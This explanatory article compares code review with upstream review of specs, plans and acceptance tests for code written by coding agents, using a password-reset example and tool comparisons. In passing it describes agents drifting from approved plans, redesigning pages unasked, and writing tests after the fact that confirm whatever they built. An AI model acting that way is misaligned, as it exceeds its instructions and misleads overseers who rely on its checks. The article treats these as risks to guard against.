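# Reviewing specifications, plans and tests instead of diffs when agents write the code

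## What is reviewed when a person does not review the diff?

A coding agent is a language model that plans a change to a program, edits the files, runs commands and tests, and submits the result with little human help. A second programmer usually reads such a change before it is added to the team's shared code. This practice is hard to keep up with agents, because they write code much faster than anyone can read it. Some programmers and companies now want people to approve a written statement of what the software must do, a plan for building it, or the tests it must pass. In upstream review, a person approves those documents before the code exists or instead of reading it.

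### Code review and its two jobs

Teams keep their programs in a source control system, which Newman (2026), in *Anthropic’s Scion*, likens to a Google Drive for code. To change the program, a developer or an agent edits a copy and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edits into the shared version. Automatic checks run on the pull request. In code review, a colleague looks at the diff, a line-by-line record of what the change adds and removes, then comments, may ask for corrections, and approves or refuses the change. Code review developed from a more laborious process that Michael Fagan formalised in 1976, in which a group went through the code line by line in long meetings.

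In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft about why they review code, and 44% put finding defects first. The researchers also sorted 570 comments from actual reviews. Only 78 (14%) were about a defect, usually a small slip of logic such as a wrong condition, and five of those were about security. Another 165 were about making code tidier or more readable. The count is a poor measure of what the reviews were worth, since one comment about a security hole may be worth fifty about tidiness, but it does suggest that reviewers caught fewer deep faults than they and their managers hoped.

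The other job is to spread understanding of the code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026), a post written with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, lists the same two jobs: finding and fixing problems before release, and building shared knowledge of the code across the team. All but one of the Microsoft interviewees mentioned learning as a reason to review. One developer copied in a mailing list for the whole team just so everybody would know the change was coming.

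Reviewing diffs both catches bugs and familiarizes reviewers with the code, and the two are hard to separate. In the Microsoft survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, which respondents described as deeper and more likely to catch subtle defects. A reviewer may spot a fault because of diffs she read months earlier. A team that stops reading diffs therefore needs other ways to catch bugs and to keep its members familiar with the code.

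### More changes than readers

Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to keep up because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it. Agents now write code faster than senior engineers can read it.

One measure of the reversal comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, whose staff work in a monorepo, a single store for all the company's code. Anthropic (2026) reports that an average of about 2,500 changes a day entered it in May 2026, and more than 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure probably overstates the growth, because it appears to be a peak compared with an average. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September.

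Even the lower number is too high for people to read every change line by line. If each change got only five minutes, the May volume would need 26 people reading diffs for eight hours a day. A volume of 17,000 would need 177 people, and 30,000 would need more than 300.

### A password-reset link, in four documents

Suppose a website emails a password reset link that never expires and can be reused. The owner asks a coding agent to make the link work only once and expire after 30 minutes. Before writing any code, the agent drafts a specification, or spec, which is a written statement of what the software must do and when the result counts as correct.

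1. The site emails a reset link to a user who asks for one.
2. The link works once.
3. The link expires after 30 minutes.

Real specs are longer. In *I said code review was dead. Here’s what I got wrong*, Aviator, which sells tools for this way of working, reports that one of its teams spent two days writing and reviewing a spec with 65 acceptance criteria for a feature that came to about 6,000 lines of code. The method is usually called spec-driven development, and in it a written spec, usually drafted with an agent, guides the agent's implementation.

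Next comes the plan, a written statement of how the agent intends to make the change, with its files, steps, design choices and checks.

1. Add two columns, `sent_at` and `used_at`, to the table of reset links.
2. Fill in `sent_at` when the site emails a link.
3. In `redeem()`, refuse a link that already has a `used_at` time or is more than 30 minutes old.
4. Fill in `used_at` after saving the new password.
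5. Add tests for a fresh, a used and an expired link, and run all the tests.

The owner can judge the spec without being a programmer, but to judge the plan she has to know what a table is and whether `redeem()` is the right place for the check.

An acceptance test is a test of behaviour that someone who wanted the change would recognise as evidence of its delivery. Many teams write such tests in a pattern called Given/When/Then, which sets out a situation, an event and the expected result:

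> **Given** a reset link that the site sent at 12:00
> **When** the user tries to set a new password with it at 12:31
> **Then** the site refuses the link

A short piece of test code turns those lines into something that a computer can run after every change. Last comes the code itself. Here is the central part of the diff, where a plus marks an added line, a minus marks a removed one, and the rest is there for context:

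```diff
 def redeem(link, new_password):
-    if link is None:
+    if link is None or link.used_at is not None:
+        raise LinkRefused()
+    if now() - link.sent_at > timedelta(minutes=30):
         raise LinkRefused()
     save_password(link.user, new_password)
+    link.used_at = now()
+    link.save()
```

The full diff would also include changes to the database, the code that sends the email and the tests. An upstream reviewer reads the three items above instead of the whole diff, which a traditional reviewer would read.

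### The chain from intent to code

Put in order, the example makes a chain:

**intent → spec → plan and tests → code**

The intent exists only in the owner's head. Morris (2026), in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, calls everything produced from it an intermediate artefact, a means of getting from an idea to working software. Each artefact is a translation of an earlier one and can be wrong. A person who approves the spec and then accepts the code is trusting every translation after the spec.

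One thing to review is whether the spec matches what the owner meant. "The link works once" can fail this check because some mail systems open every link in a message to scan it for malware. If opening the link counts as using it, the link stops working before the user has seen it. An agent that built the feature that way would have followed the approved wording, but the owner would still have a broken reset page. A result that fits the words but not what the person wanted is called a misreading of intent. Tests that the agent derives from the same sentence may well contain the same mistake, in which case they pass.

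A reviewer can check whether the code follows the approved spec or plan. The agent might set the limit at 60 minutes, forget step 4 of the plan, or redesign the login page without being asked. Such departures are called implementation drift. The programmer Kent Beck, in *party of one for code review*, still finds review useful for comparing what the code does with what he asked for, because a person easily loses track of the difference at an agent's speed. Even strong advocates of upstream review accept that drift is common. Ankit Jain writes in *How to Kill the Code Review* that language models often deviate from instructions and are unreliable judges of their own work, so he wants scripts with a pass or fail result to do the checking.

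The tests may also check too little. The test above passes if the site refuses the link at 12:31, but it would also pass if the site refused every link. A second test with a fresh link would catch that fault, but other gaps are harder to anticipate. In the diff above, two simultaneous requests can both pass the `used_at` check before either records a use, so the link works twice. A careful reader of the diff might notice this, but the 12:31 test can't detect it. Neither the spec nor the tests cover some implementation-level defects, such as a slow database query or reset codes stored in readable form, which a thief could copy from the database.

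When nobody reads the code, it ends up following the tests wherever they conflict with the spec, because the computer runs the tests and nothing runs the spec. Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026) quotes a participant at a June 2026 retreat of senior technologists: "If the conformance tests differ from the spec, guess which one wins?" If the owner approves "30 minutes" and the agent writes a test that expects 60, the automatic checks will pass only code that uses 60. Jain therefore requires that the criteria for checking come from the spec and exist before the code. An agent that writes its tests afterwards, with its own code in view, can end up writing tests that confirm whatever it built.

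### Three proposals with one slogan

People who want to "move review upstream" agree on reading specs and plans, but they disagree, sometimes without noticing, on how much code anyone should read afterwards. A finding that plan review catches bad designs early supports the practice they all favour, but it doesn't justify skipping the diff.

The mildest proposal keeps code review and adds a review of plans before the code is written. The blog post *socialize the plan* (2026) describes a team that adopted this approach after its first large pull request from an agent. An objection to the design during code review is annoying when a person wrote the code by hand, because their work is wasted. With an agent, the author can correct the plan and run the agent again, so little work is lost and the plan is the natural thing to argue about. The team now asks colleagues for feedback on plans and on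 the steps for verifying the result. It is not ready to drop code review, though the post leaves most of the worry about the code to the person who drives the agent. This version is a weak answer to the volume of code, because it gives colleagues another document to read and saves time only if a good plan makes the diff quicker to review.

A second proposal combines upstream review with selective reading of code, based on how much harm a change would do if it were wrong, which engineers call its blast radius. In Osmani's scheme, a change to a configuration file gets an automatic style check and a glance, while a change to payments gets tests, two different AI reviewers, a security pass and a human who owns that system. *The future of software engineering* (2026) reports that some senior engineers at an earlier retreat, in February, had shifted their effort from the code to the plan before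 it, and that the group discussed sorting code into tiers to decide where a human must still look. The Claude Code team has a classifier that sets how many people must approve a change, sometimes none. This approach depends on sorting changes correctly, because nobody reads a dangerous change that is classed as harmless. The password link could be misclassified this way because its diff is only a few lines long.

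Jain proposes a radical rule that humans must not review code. People approve specs, plans, constraints and acceptance criteria. After that, the process relies on competing attempts by different agents, automatic checks, narrow limits on which files an agent may touch, and a second agent that verifies the first one's work. A third agent may then try to break it. Osmani describes a developer who works much like this, Kun Chen, formerly a senior engineer at Meta. Chen merges around 40 pull requests a day, has largely stopped reading code, and puts his effort into detailed plans and automatic checks that code must pass before it is merged. But he works alone, and Osmani thinks the same habits would do real damage on a team with many users and an old codebase.

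Even in the radical version, Jain wants some changes to go to a human automatically, however confident the agent is, such as new dependencies, changes to a database's structure, and anything that touches authentication. The password link touches authentication and adds two columns to a table, so a person would look at it, and in practice his proposal is close to the selective kind. In his later article for Aviator, which he runs, he also grants that the tools are not ready and that most teams are somewhere between full review and full trust.

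The proposals also differ on how to preserve code review's second function, which is to teach and spread information. *socialize the plan* adopts Jain's point that human work moves upstream, but criticizes him for having no plan to preserve this function, and proposes discussing plans with colleagues. Jain answers this kind of objection by arguing that the spec, kept under version control next to the code, becomes the project's unit of knowledge. He is partly right. A newcomer who reads the spec for the reset link learns that it expires after 30 minutes, and learns this faster than from the diff. But she does not learn that the check is in `redeem()` or that two simultaneous clicks can get past it, and she will want to know both when the link malfunctions.

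## How does a spec-first workflow run, and where does a person approve?

Several tools set a procedure for getting from intent to code. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, counted spec files in public GitHub repositories. Three tools that developers choose for themselves had the most: Amazon's Kiro, GitHub's Spec Kit and Fission AI's OpenSpec. All three give a coding agent commands and templates for writing down what it will build before it builds it. They differ most in their approval gates, the points where work stops until a person accepts the current document or change.

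### One change from request to merge

Spec Kit has the most steps, so it is a good example of the full workflow. GitHub's *Quick Start Guide* lists nine commands for a production feature and five for a smaller one. A team runs the first of the nine once per project to record rules for all later changes, such as a requirement to validate all user input.

The owner of the password-reset page starts by typing a request. GitHub advises her to describe what she wants and why, and to leave the technology for later. If the site already exists, GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* also advises her to name what must not change, such as the login page. She can still change her mind by retyping one sentence, because nobody else has done any work yet.

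The agent turns the request into a draft spec and then asks about anything that seems unclear. Here, it could usefully ask whether opening the link counts as using it, or only setting a new password. The owner's answer goes into the spec. OpenSpec puts the questions earlier, in an optional `explore` step where the agent reads the code and lays out options before any document exists. In both cases the agent needs to ask because only the owner knows the answer, and it will otherwise guess.

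She then reads and edits the draft. The spec is an ordinary text file, so she can correct a line herself or tell the agent what is wrong and let it redraft. If she rejects the spec at this point, redoing it takes a few minutes, because no other document depends on it yet.

Next the agent writes the plan. The owner, or a programmer she works with, names the technology to use and judges whether the design will work. Spec Kit can also generate a checklist of questions about the spec, which GitHub likens to unit tests for requirements. The reviewer ticks an item when she finds that part of the spec complete, clear and consistent, so a tick doesn't show whether the code is correct.

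Rejecting a plan takes little work if only the plan is wrong. If the plan reveals a mistake in the spec, the spec and every document after it have to change. Kiro's *Requirements-First Workflow* explains that the user edits the requirements and clicks Refine, and Kiro then updates the design and tasks to match. This is little work for the agent but more for the person, who may already have approved the old design and task list and must then either read both again or approve the new versions unread.

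The agent then breaks the plan into a list of tasks, ordered by dependency. Another command compares the spec, plan and tasks and reports conflicts and gaps. It doesn't edit the documents, so the owner corrects the faulty one and runs the comparison again. This is the last point at which the owner can reject the work without discarding any code.

Before implementation, Spec Kit checks the checklist. If any item is still open, it prompts the owner to confirm whether to continue, and the owner can simply answer yes. The agent then works through the tasks. Rejecting the work after this point means discarding code. An agent can rewrite code with little effort, but someone first has to find out what is wrong with it, which may require reading it.

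To verify the code, the agent compares it with the spec, the plan and the tasks, and adds a task for each gap. The owner repeats implementation and comparison until no gaps remain. The comparison might well catch a limit of 60 minutes where the spec sets 30. If the spec allows a mail scanner to use up a link, the comparison would miss that problem because it checks the code against the spec. It also relies on one language model to judge another's work, which Jain wanted to avoid.

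GitHub's procedure ends with a pull request, and its guide for existing projects has people review the code and the documents together. As GitHub documents it, Spec Kit therefore adds reading before code review without removing any. A rejection at this point causes more rework than one at any earlier stage, since an objection to the intent sends the owner back to the spec and through all the later steps again.

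### Where each tool stops for a person

The table draws on the tools' own documentation and on a comparison of it by Agarwal and colleagues.

| | Spec Kit | Kiro | OpenSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents for one change | `spec.md`, `plan.md`, `tasks.md` | `requirements.md`, `design.md`, `tasks.md` | `proposal.md`, changes to the specs, `design.md` for bigger changes, `tasks.md` |
| Approval before the code | The user runs each step; the agent asks before coding if checklist items are open | The user confirms each document before Kiro writes the next | None required |
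| Faster route | Leave out the questions, the checklist and the comparison of documents | Quick Spec, with no gates between documents | The standard route already drafts everything at once |
| Check after the code | Agent compares code with documents and adds missing tasks | Optional tests derived from the requirements | Agent compares code with documents and reports gaps |

Kiro's standard workflow has the strictest approval gates. A user can also start from the design and have Kiro derive the requirements from it, which suits a system that must meet strict speed targets or a design that already exists. The requirements then describe what the design can deliver, so a reviewer has more reason to check that they still match what she wanted. For bugs, Kiro's *Specs* describes a workflow that replaces the requirements with an analysis of the fault, and the reset link could reasonably be handled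 this way. For features the user understands well, Quick Spec asks its questions at the start and then goes straight to a finished task list.

OpenSpec's *Concepts* argues against gates that make people finish one phase before starting another, because requirements change as people learn more about the codebase. One command drafts the proposal, requirements, design and tasks together, and the user can edit any of them at any time, even after coding has begun. But OpenSpec's *Reviewing a Change* says the agreement between person and agent means something only if the person reads what the agent drafted. It also says that the review before coding saves the most, and that people skip it.

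A tool can make the agent wait for approval without ensuring that the person has read the document. In Spec Kit the owner moves on by typing the next command, and in Kiro by confirming, and she can do either without opening the document. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed some practitioners who approved phases after only skimming them. The gates are still useful because they show a person one document at a time and let her stop the agent before it bases three more on a mistake. OpenSpec also offers this as an option, and its *Examples & Recipes* recommends drafting and reviewing the documents one by one when a change is complex or risky.

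### Writing a requirement in EARS

Kiro writes its requirements in a pattern called EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. As Kiro's *Feature Specs* gives it, the pattern is:

> WHEN [condition or event] THE SYSTEM SHALL [expected behaviour]

The second line of the reset spec was "The link works once." In EARS it could become:

> WHEN a user submits a new password through a reset link that has already set a password, THE SYSTEM SHALL refuse the request and keep the current password.

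The pattern requires the writer to name an event, which defines what "works" means. A mail scanner that opens the link does not use it up, because it submits no password. A tester can also work directly from the sentence by setting a password through a link, submitting another through the same link, and checking that the site refuses it and that the first password still works.

Requirements in this form can still be vague or wrong, although Amazon describes them as unambiguous. "WHEN a user uses a link again THE SYSTEM SHALL refuse it" fits the pattern and is as vague as the original. "WHEN anyone opens a reset link THE SYSTEM SHALL mark it as used" is precise, but it describes the broken page that the owner doesn't want. Kiro has an optional analysis that looks for ambiguities, conflicts and gaps in the requirements, and it might flag the vague version. The precise one contradicts nothing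 else in the spec, so the owner will probably have to catch it herself, though EARS makes the mistake easier to see.

OpenSpec states each rule in a similar sentence with SHALL or MUST, followed by at least one Given/When/Then scenario as an example. A reader who misses the problem in a general rule about opening links may notice it in a scenario that begins with a mail scanner.

### Plan mode, the lighter form

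Many changes are too small for three or four documents. Some coding agents have a plan mode for these, including Claude Code and Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent). *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) describes how plan mode works in Cursor, which introduced it in October 2025. When the developer asks for a change, the agent inspects the code, finds the relevant files and drafts a plan. The developer edits or approves the plan, and the agent then writes the code.

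Plan mode has only one approval gate, and the document reviewed there mixes what to build with how to build it. For the reset link, the owner would probably see something like the five steps about `sent_at`, `used_at` and `redeem()`. If she isn't a programmer, she can't tell from those steps whether the link will still work after a mail scanner opens it. Plan mode suits a developer who already knows what she wants and needs to check the agent's plan for building it.

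Abubakar and colleagues searched 36,710 GitHub repositories in May 2026 to find out what such plans contain, looking in the plan folders of Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini. Only ten repositories had any plans. They held 85 in total, averaging 876 words. A single Salesforce project accounted for 66 of them, and one developer had added 64 of those. Of the 85 plans, 78 appear in just one commit, so nobody revised them after saving them.

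The researchers sorted the sections of each plan by the guidance they give the agent. Excluding sections that only state the goal or scope, the most common kind was implementation steps, in 54 plans, followed by the files and locations to change, in 46, and testing and validation, in 40. The researchers suggest that a plan missing any of these three probably gives too little guidance to work from. At least 45 of the 85 plans fail that standard because they have no section on testing, though some may mention tests under another heading.

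The study is better evidence of what plans contain than of how many people write them. More than three quarters of the plans came from one project, so the exact ranking could easily change in a wider sample, although implementation steps still ranked first when the researchers excluded that project. The search would also have missed any plans that developers kept on their own machines, pasted into pull requests or saved in other folders. The study does show that plans rarely end up in the folders meant for them, where a colleague could look them up later.

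### What happens to the spec afterwards

After the agent builds the reset link, the team has to decide what to do with the spec. Agarwal and colleagues found that practitioners handle this in three different ways.

Some teams keep a living spec, which describes how the system behaves now, and update it with every change. If they later shorten the limit from 30 minutes to 15, they change the number in the spec. Others keep their specs as a record, adding a new file for each change and leaving the old ones alone, so one file has 30 minutes and a later one has 15. A few throw the spec away after the build and rely on the acceptance tests, the issue tracker or notes kept next to the code.

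OpenSpec keeps both a living spec and a record of each change. For each change, the agent writes a delta spec, which lists only the requirements it adds, modifies or removes. When the user archives the finished change, OpenSpec merges the delta into the main spec and moves the change's whole folder, including the delta spec, to an archive under a dated name. A delta spec is in effect a diff of the system's behaviour, so a reviewer can read one modified requirement about the time limit without rereading everything about logins. Kiro keeps a living spec for each feature. GitHub leaves the choice of approach to the team.

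A living spec needs constant upkeep. A single missed update makes it false, a problem known as spec decay, and both people and agents may keep relying on it. An accumulating record needs no upkeep, because each file describes only what the team wanted at the time. But nobody can learn the current rule from one file, and an agent that finds the old files among the code may follow an instruction that the team dropped long ago. The record also grows quickly. In the OpenSpec projects that Agarwal and colleagues sampled, archived changes outnumbered living specs by almost three to one.

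A discarded spec can't mislead anyone. O'Reilly Radar's *When AI Writes the Code, Specifications Need an Exit Strategy* similarly argues that documents such as research notes and design records belong in a project only when uncertainty justifies them, because each extra one burdens the human reviewer and is hard to keep consistent with the others. That advice is sensible for a team that still reads the code, but much harder to follow for one that has stopped, because once the spec is gone, its members have read neither the code nor any current description of it. Jain's idea of the spec as the project's unit of knowledge depends on somebody keeping the spec up to date.

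### What to look for at each gate

The most practical advice is in OpenSpec's review guide, which orders the documents so that a reviewer can stop as early as possible if something is wrong.

She checks whether the proposal, which restates the request, describes the problem she raised and whether it adds anything. If the agent has added a redesign of the login page, she should fix the proposal before reading on.

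When reviewing the spec, she checks that every requirement is specific enough to test and that each scenario exercises the requirement above it. Omissions are the most valuable thing to find, because the agent writes down what she said and she has to notice what she forgot. The three-line reset spec, for example, leaves out whether the first link still works after a user asks for a second. OpenSpec suggests asking whether she would be happy if the system did exactly what the spec describes and nothing more.

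The plan's reviewer needs to be a programmer. Amazon asks her to confirm that the design meets all the requirements and that the team can maintain it. GitHub adds that in an existing project, the design should reuse the architecture, libraries and test conventions already there. She can sometimes catch a deep fault at this stage. For example, the reset plan checks `used_at` in step 3 and fills it in only after saving the password, in step 4. A reviewer who asks what happens when two requests arrive between those steps has found the double-use bug before any code exists, though this takes much the same skill as finding it in the diff.

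When the reviewer checks the task list, each task should trace back to a requirement. A task that doesn't is either unnecessary or a sign that the spec is incomplete. A single task called "implement the feature" is too broad, because it hides the decisions the reviewer wanted to see.

After the agent writes the code, OpenSpec's `verify` command reports whether the agent finished every task, met the intent of each requirement and kept to the design. In the guide's example, all eight tasks are complete and all the requirements have code, but one scenario has no test. The command doesn't block the user from archiving the change, so the user has to read the warnings. The user should also compare the numbers in the tests with those in the spec.

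OpenSpec's guide estimates that the review before coding takes about two minutes. That is believable for its example, a dark mode switch, but Aviator's team needed two days to write and review its 65 criteria. The guide recommends matching effort to risk, with a twenty-second skim for a typo and every review question for a change that touches logins, payments or data that can't be recovered. The reset link is a small change, but it affects logins, so every question applies.

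## Why approve intent before the code exists instead of reading the code?

Reading a spec and a plan carefully takes time that the team could spend on the diff. People who recommend reading the documents instead give several reasons, some much stronger than others.

### One wrong line in a plan

Perhaps the best-known reason is that early mistakes multiply. In *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents*, Dex Horthy (2025) argues that a bad line of a plan "could lead to hundreds of bad lines of code". A misunderstanding in the research before the plan, such as a wrong idea of where the codebase handles some function, could lead to thousands. Horthy founded HumanLayer, which sells tools for this way of working. A colleague of his was submitting 2,000 lines of complex code every few days, and he couldn't keep reading it all, but he could read a 200-line plan. By those figures, the plan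 is a tenth as long as the code and a bad line in it could produce at least a hundred times as many bad lines of code, so time spent reviewing the plan protects far more code than the same time spent on the diff.

He gives an example from BAML, a codebase of 300,000 lines in a language he barely knew. He asked an agent to research a bug, and it concluded there was no bug. After a short read, he threw the research out and asked for a new version. The agent then wrote a plan from the new research and a fix from the plan, and a maintainer had approved the fix by the next morning.

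In *Poison Valleys*, Skarich (2026) tested whether a mistake does more damage in a plan than in the explanation behind it. Skarich added a faulty new feature to each of two open-source Python packages and asked language models to repair it. One package keeps a queue of jobs on disk, and its new feature had to claim several jobs at once, or none of them if anything failed partway. Each model received a written explanation of the bug and a written plan for fixing it, and Skarich planted a plausible mistake in one, the other or both. One mistake was to assume that marking each claimed job as free again after a failure is as good as never having claimed it, when another program can see the half-finished claim in the meantime.

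When only the explanation contained the mistake, 21.9% of the queue repairs failed, compared with 54.7% when only the plan did. For the other package, which finds shortest paths through a network, the rates were 53.4% and 83.0%. Both gaps were still about 30 percentage points after evening out the mix of models and mistakes. When the plan was already wrong, a matching mistake in the explanation raised the failure rate only slightly.

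This is good evidence for checking the plan, since repairs with a correct plan failed far less often, even when the model was shown a wrong explanation. It is weaker evidence for Horthy's ratio, because Skarich measured how often repairs failed, not how many lines were wrong, and did not compare mistakes in the plan with mistakes in the code. Nearly half of the queue repairs succeeded despite a wrong plan, so the models must have ignored or worked around some of the mistakes. Stronger models may do this more often. On the path-finding task, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 35.0% of all its attempts and Qwen 3.8 Flash in 4.7%.

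A poor plan can be worse than none. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 attempts by a coding agent, running on four models, to fix real bugs. The agent's standard plan is to find the faulty code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The agent fixed more bugs with this plan than without one, but it did worse with a subpar plan than with none. Extra steps early in the plan could also lower the success rate, even when they reflected good practice. These plans are general routines, so the result bears only indirectly on a design like the five steps for the reset link, but it suggests that a reviewer who adds steps to a plan can make the code worse.

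Horthy's ratio also counts lines, which is a poor measure of harm. If the reset spec treats opening the link as using it, the code and the tests will both be wrong, and the owner can prevent this by correcting one sentence. But if an agent stores reset codes in readable form, it could expose every account with a pending reset, even though the mistake is perhaps one line of code and may not be in the plan. The ratio applies only to mistakes that are already in the plan, so it doesn't show that later mistakes are few or harmless.

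A reviewer also has to recognise the bad line. Horthy and a colleague once spent seven hours trying to remove a set of dependencies from Parquet Java. The agent's research had not followed the chain of dependencies far enough, and neither of them knew the codebase well enough to notice in time. Horthy concluded that such work probably needs at least one expert in the codebase. He has since gone back to reviewing code as well, according to AI Engineer's profile *Dex Horthy*.

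### Does a late fix cost more?

An older argument is that a mistake costs more to fix the later a team finds it. Barry Boehm published this claim in 1976 and developed it in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, with data from large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. The cost rose about a hundredfold for the larger projects, even before delivery, but Boehm found that it rose less steeply for small ones. Steve McConnell later explained why one might expect this increase. Changing one sentence of a requirement can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation.

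Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the evidence and found that nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or his related papers. They identified nine sources with real project data but usually could not get the underlying figures. A 2004 report on NASA projects had listed nine sets of numbers as studies of the effect, but only Boehm's came from actual projects, and four of the others were fictitious examples.

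The researchers then tested the claim on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers logged their work by the minute and recorded the stage at which each fault arose and the stage at which they removed it. The researchers divided the time spent on each round of review or testing by the number of faults removed in it. The table gives the median result, in minutes per fault.

| Where the fault arose | First review | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
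|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 | 24 | too few cases | too few cases |
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Unit tests check small pieces of a program, integration tests check the pieces together, and system tests check the whole. Faults in the requirements took longer to fix in the later tests, but the times varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. The only significant increase was for planning faults, which took three times as long to fix in unit testing as in the first review. No increase came close to a hundredfold. The method should also have made an increase easier to find, because the time spent running slow tests was included in the time recorded for the few faults they caught.

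The study doesn't show that early review is a waste of time. All 171 teams used the Team Software Process, a method from the Software Engineering Institute, where two of the four researchers worked. Teams that use it routinely review their requirements and designs, and these teams removed 44% of their faults before coding began. The results therefore show how much effort it takes to fix the faults that early review missed, but they don't show what happens to a team without early review. Most of the projects were also small, with a median of six people and 61 days, and the records stop before delivery.

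McConnell's explanation is also weaker now, because an agent can change hundreds of lines and dozens of tests in minutes. The slow part is the human work of noticing the mistake and checking the new version. Suppose again that the reset spec treats opening the link as using it. If the owner notices this in the draft, she edits a sentence. If she notices it while testing the finished page, she edits the same sentence, waits for the agent and retests the page, which is not much worse. If she notices it after release, users have already been locked out of their accounts, which fast coding can't undo.

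The argument that catching mistakes early saves effort is therefore strongest for mistakes that would otherwise reach users. The mail-scanner problem is one of these, because the owner's own mail system may not scan links, so testing the feature might not reveal it. The argument is weak for mistakes that anyone would notice on first use, such as an error message that makes no sense. It may well take less effort to find those by letting the agent build something and looking at the result.

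### Talking earlier instead of reading later

Some critics of code review say it was never an efficient way to find faults. Beck thinks Fagan's formal inspections were too tedious and the casual reviews that followed too shallow. An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly cites Kellan Elliott-McRae's doubt that code review has ever justified its cost, and calls the practice an expensive solution to fairly minor problems. In the Microsoft study, a small share of review comments were about defects, which fits this view.

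In the data from the 171 projects, careful code review found faults about as quickly as testing did. Developers needed a median of 10 minutes to find and fix a coding fault by reviewing the code, against 12 to 16 minutes by testing. They used checklists of their own past mistakes, so their reviews were probably much more thorough than a quick approval of a pull request. The better objection to review is that it takes a person about ten minutes per fault, while agents can produce code and faults far faster than that.

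Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, makes a different case against routine review in "Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code" (*Rachel's Ramblings*, 2026). She wrote it in response to Brian Houck of DX, a company that studies developer productivity, after the two disagreed on a panel.

Houck gives his side in Engineering Enablement's *what are code reviews even for*. He agrees that people can't read everything. At Meta, the amount of significant code in each human-submitted change rose by 106% in a year, and the share of changes reviewed within a day is falling. He praises RADAR, a Meta system that uses automatic checks to approve lower-risk changes and leaves riskier ones to people. Meta merged more than 331,000 changes this way and later reverted them about a third as often as others. That comparison favors RADAR because it handles only changes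 that looked fairly safe to begin with.

Houck worries about losses that take longer to appear. Junior developers learn how experienced ones think by watching them question a change. Reviewers learn the reasons for a design, which they may need during an outage months later. A company that automates one harmless review after another makes a reasonable decision each time, but eventually few people understand the system. Houck calls this growing gap between what software does and what its owners understand "cognitive debt", a term he borrows from the researcher Margaret-Anne Storey. One developer he quotes also raised accountability, saying "my approval puts my name on it."

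Laycock shares the worry about understanding, but she asks why a team would wait for finished code to have the important conversations. People who want to explore alternatives should do so before building one. Juniors learn more by pairing with an experienced colleague on a problem than by reading the solution afterwards. A team that wants a consistent architecture can design it together and turn the main rules into fitness functions, which are automatic tests of a system's structure. Tools can check formatting and look for known security problems. People would still review code, but only in exceptional cases, such as when a change alters the basic architecture, crosses a sensitive security boundary, or leaves the team unsure.

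Laycock is right that the end is a bad time to discuss a design. But she recommends that people work together, which is quite different from one person approving a document. Pairing takes two people's time at once, and a developer who supervises several agents alone has no one to pair with. A team that replaces diff review with spec approval but never starts pairing will suffer the loss Houck describes without Laycock's remedy for it.

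Martinelli (2026), in *Shift Left Needs Artifacts, Not Just Conversations*, replied to Laycock that whiteboard sessions leave no record. Six months later, he writes, two of the people have left and the third remembers the decision but not the reason. He wants the team to write down use cases and business rules as well. Martinelli sells training in spec-driven development, though he admits to having seen teams write specs and then ignore them. He believes the most effective code review is a developer explaining her code aloud to a colleague. If she can't explain what the agent wrote, either she misunderstood the spec or the spec was too weak. That seems a good test, but it requires her to read the code, which upstream review was supposed to make unnecessary.

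Early conversation also does little to show whether the code works. In October, Laycock described an experiment in which a Thoughtworks team spent a week building an airline application, with agents writing all the code. The team spent about two thirds of its time at the whiteboard and one third on tests and other controls for the agents. The application ran, but its automatic checks failed so often that Laycock feared people would start ignoring them. Her colleague Martin Fowler agrees, in *Fragments* (2026), that review is for steering the codebase and communicating, not for catching bugs. In an earlier article, *Refinement Code Review*, he thought skipping review was mostly fine if the team tests well and nobody ever needs to read the code again, but he expected such code to be extremely rare. He also made an exception for security, because code can work for years before an attacker finds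 a vulnerability.

### The spec as the real program

The most radical argument is that code is now a disposable product of the spec. Horthy describes a talk in which Sean Grove compared keeping an agent's code but throwing away the prompts to keeping a compiled program but throwing away its source, which any programmer would find absurd. Grove expected that within two years people would open a Python file about as often as they now read assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces and most programmers never read.

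*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) supports this idea with an experiment. Monperrus had a language model write a 926-word spec for a simple coding agent, covering its commands, its handling of conversations and errors, and the loop in which it calls tools and reads the results. He gave the spec to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and told it in one sentence to implement the spec in a single Python file. The resulting agent worked without manual edits. He then gave it the same spec and the same sentence, and it wrote a second agent. Monperrus checked both programs by hand and found that they satisfied the spec. He concludes that the spec is the lasting record, that a team can regenerate the code from it at any time, and that reviewers should audit the spec instead of every line of code.

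The experiment shows that an agent can regenerate a small program of a familiar kind from a short description. Both programs rely on an outside language model for the difficult part, deciding what code to write. Monperrus reports no test suite and no comparison of how the two programs behave where the spec is vague. His evidence that people needn't check the generated code relies on a person's check of that code. He also leaves open how far the method scales. The company StrongDM has published a spec of about 34,900 words for a similar project, and Monperrus warns that a spec that long may contradict itself in ways that appear only in complicated cases. He also cites an OpenAI team's million-line codebase, but Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, found nothing in OpenAI's write-up about verifying what the program does.

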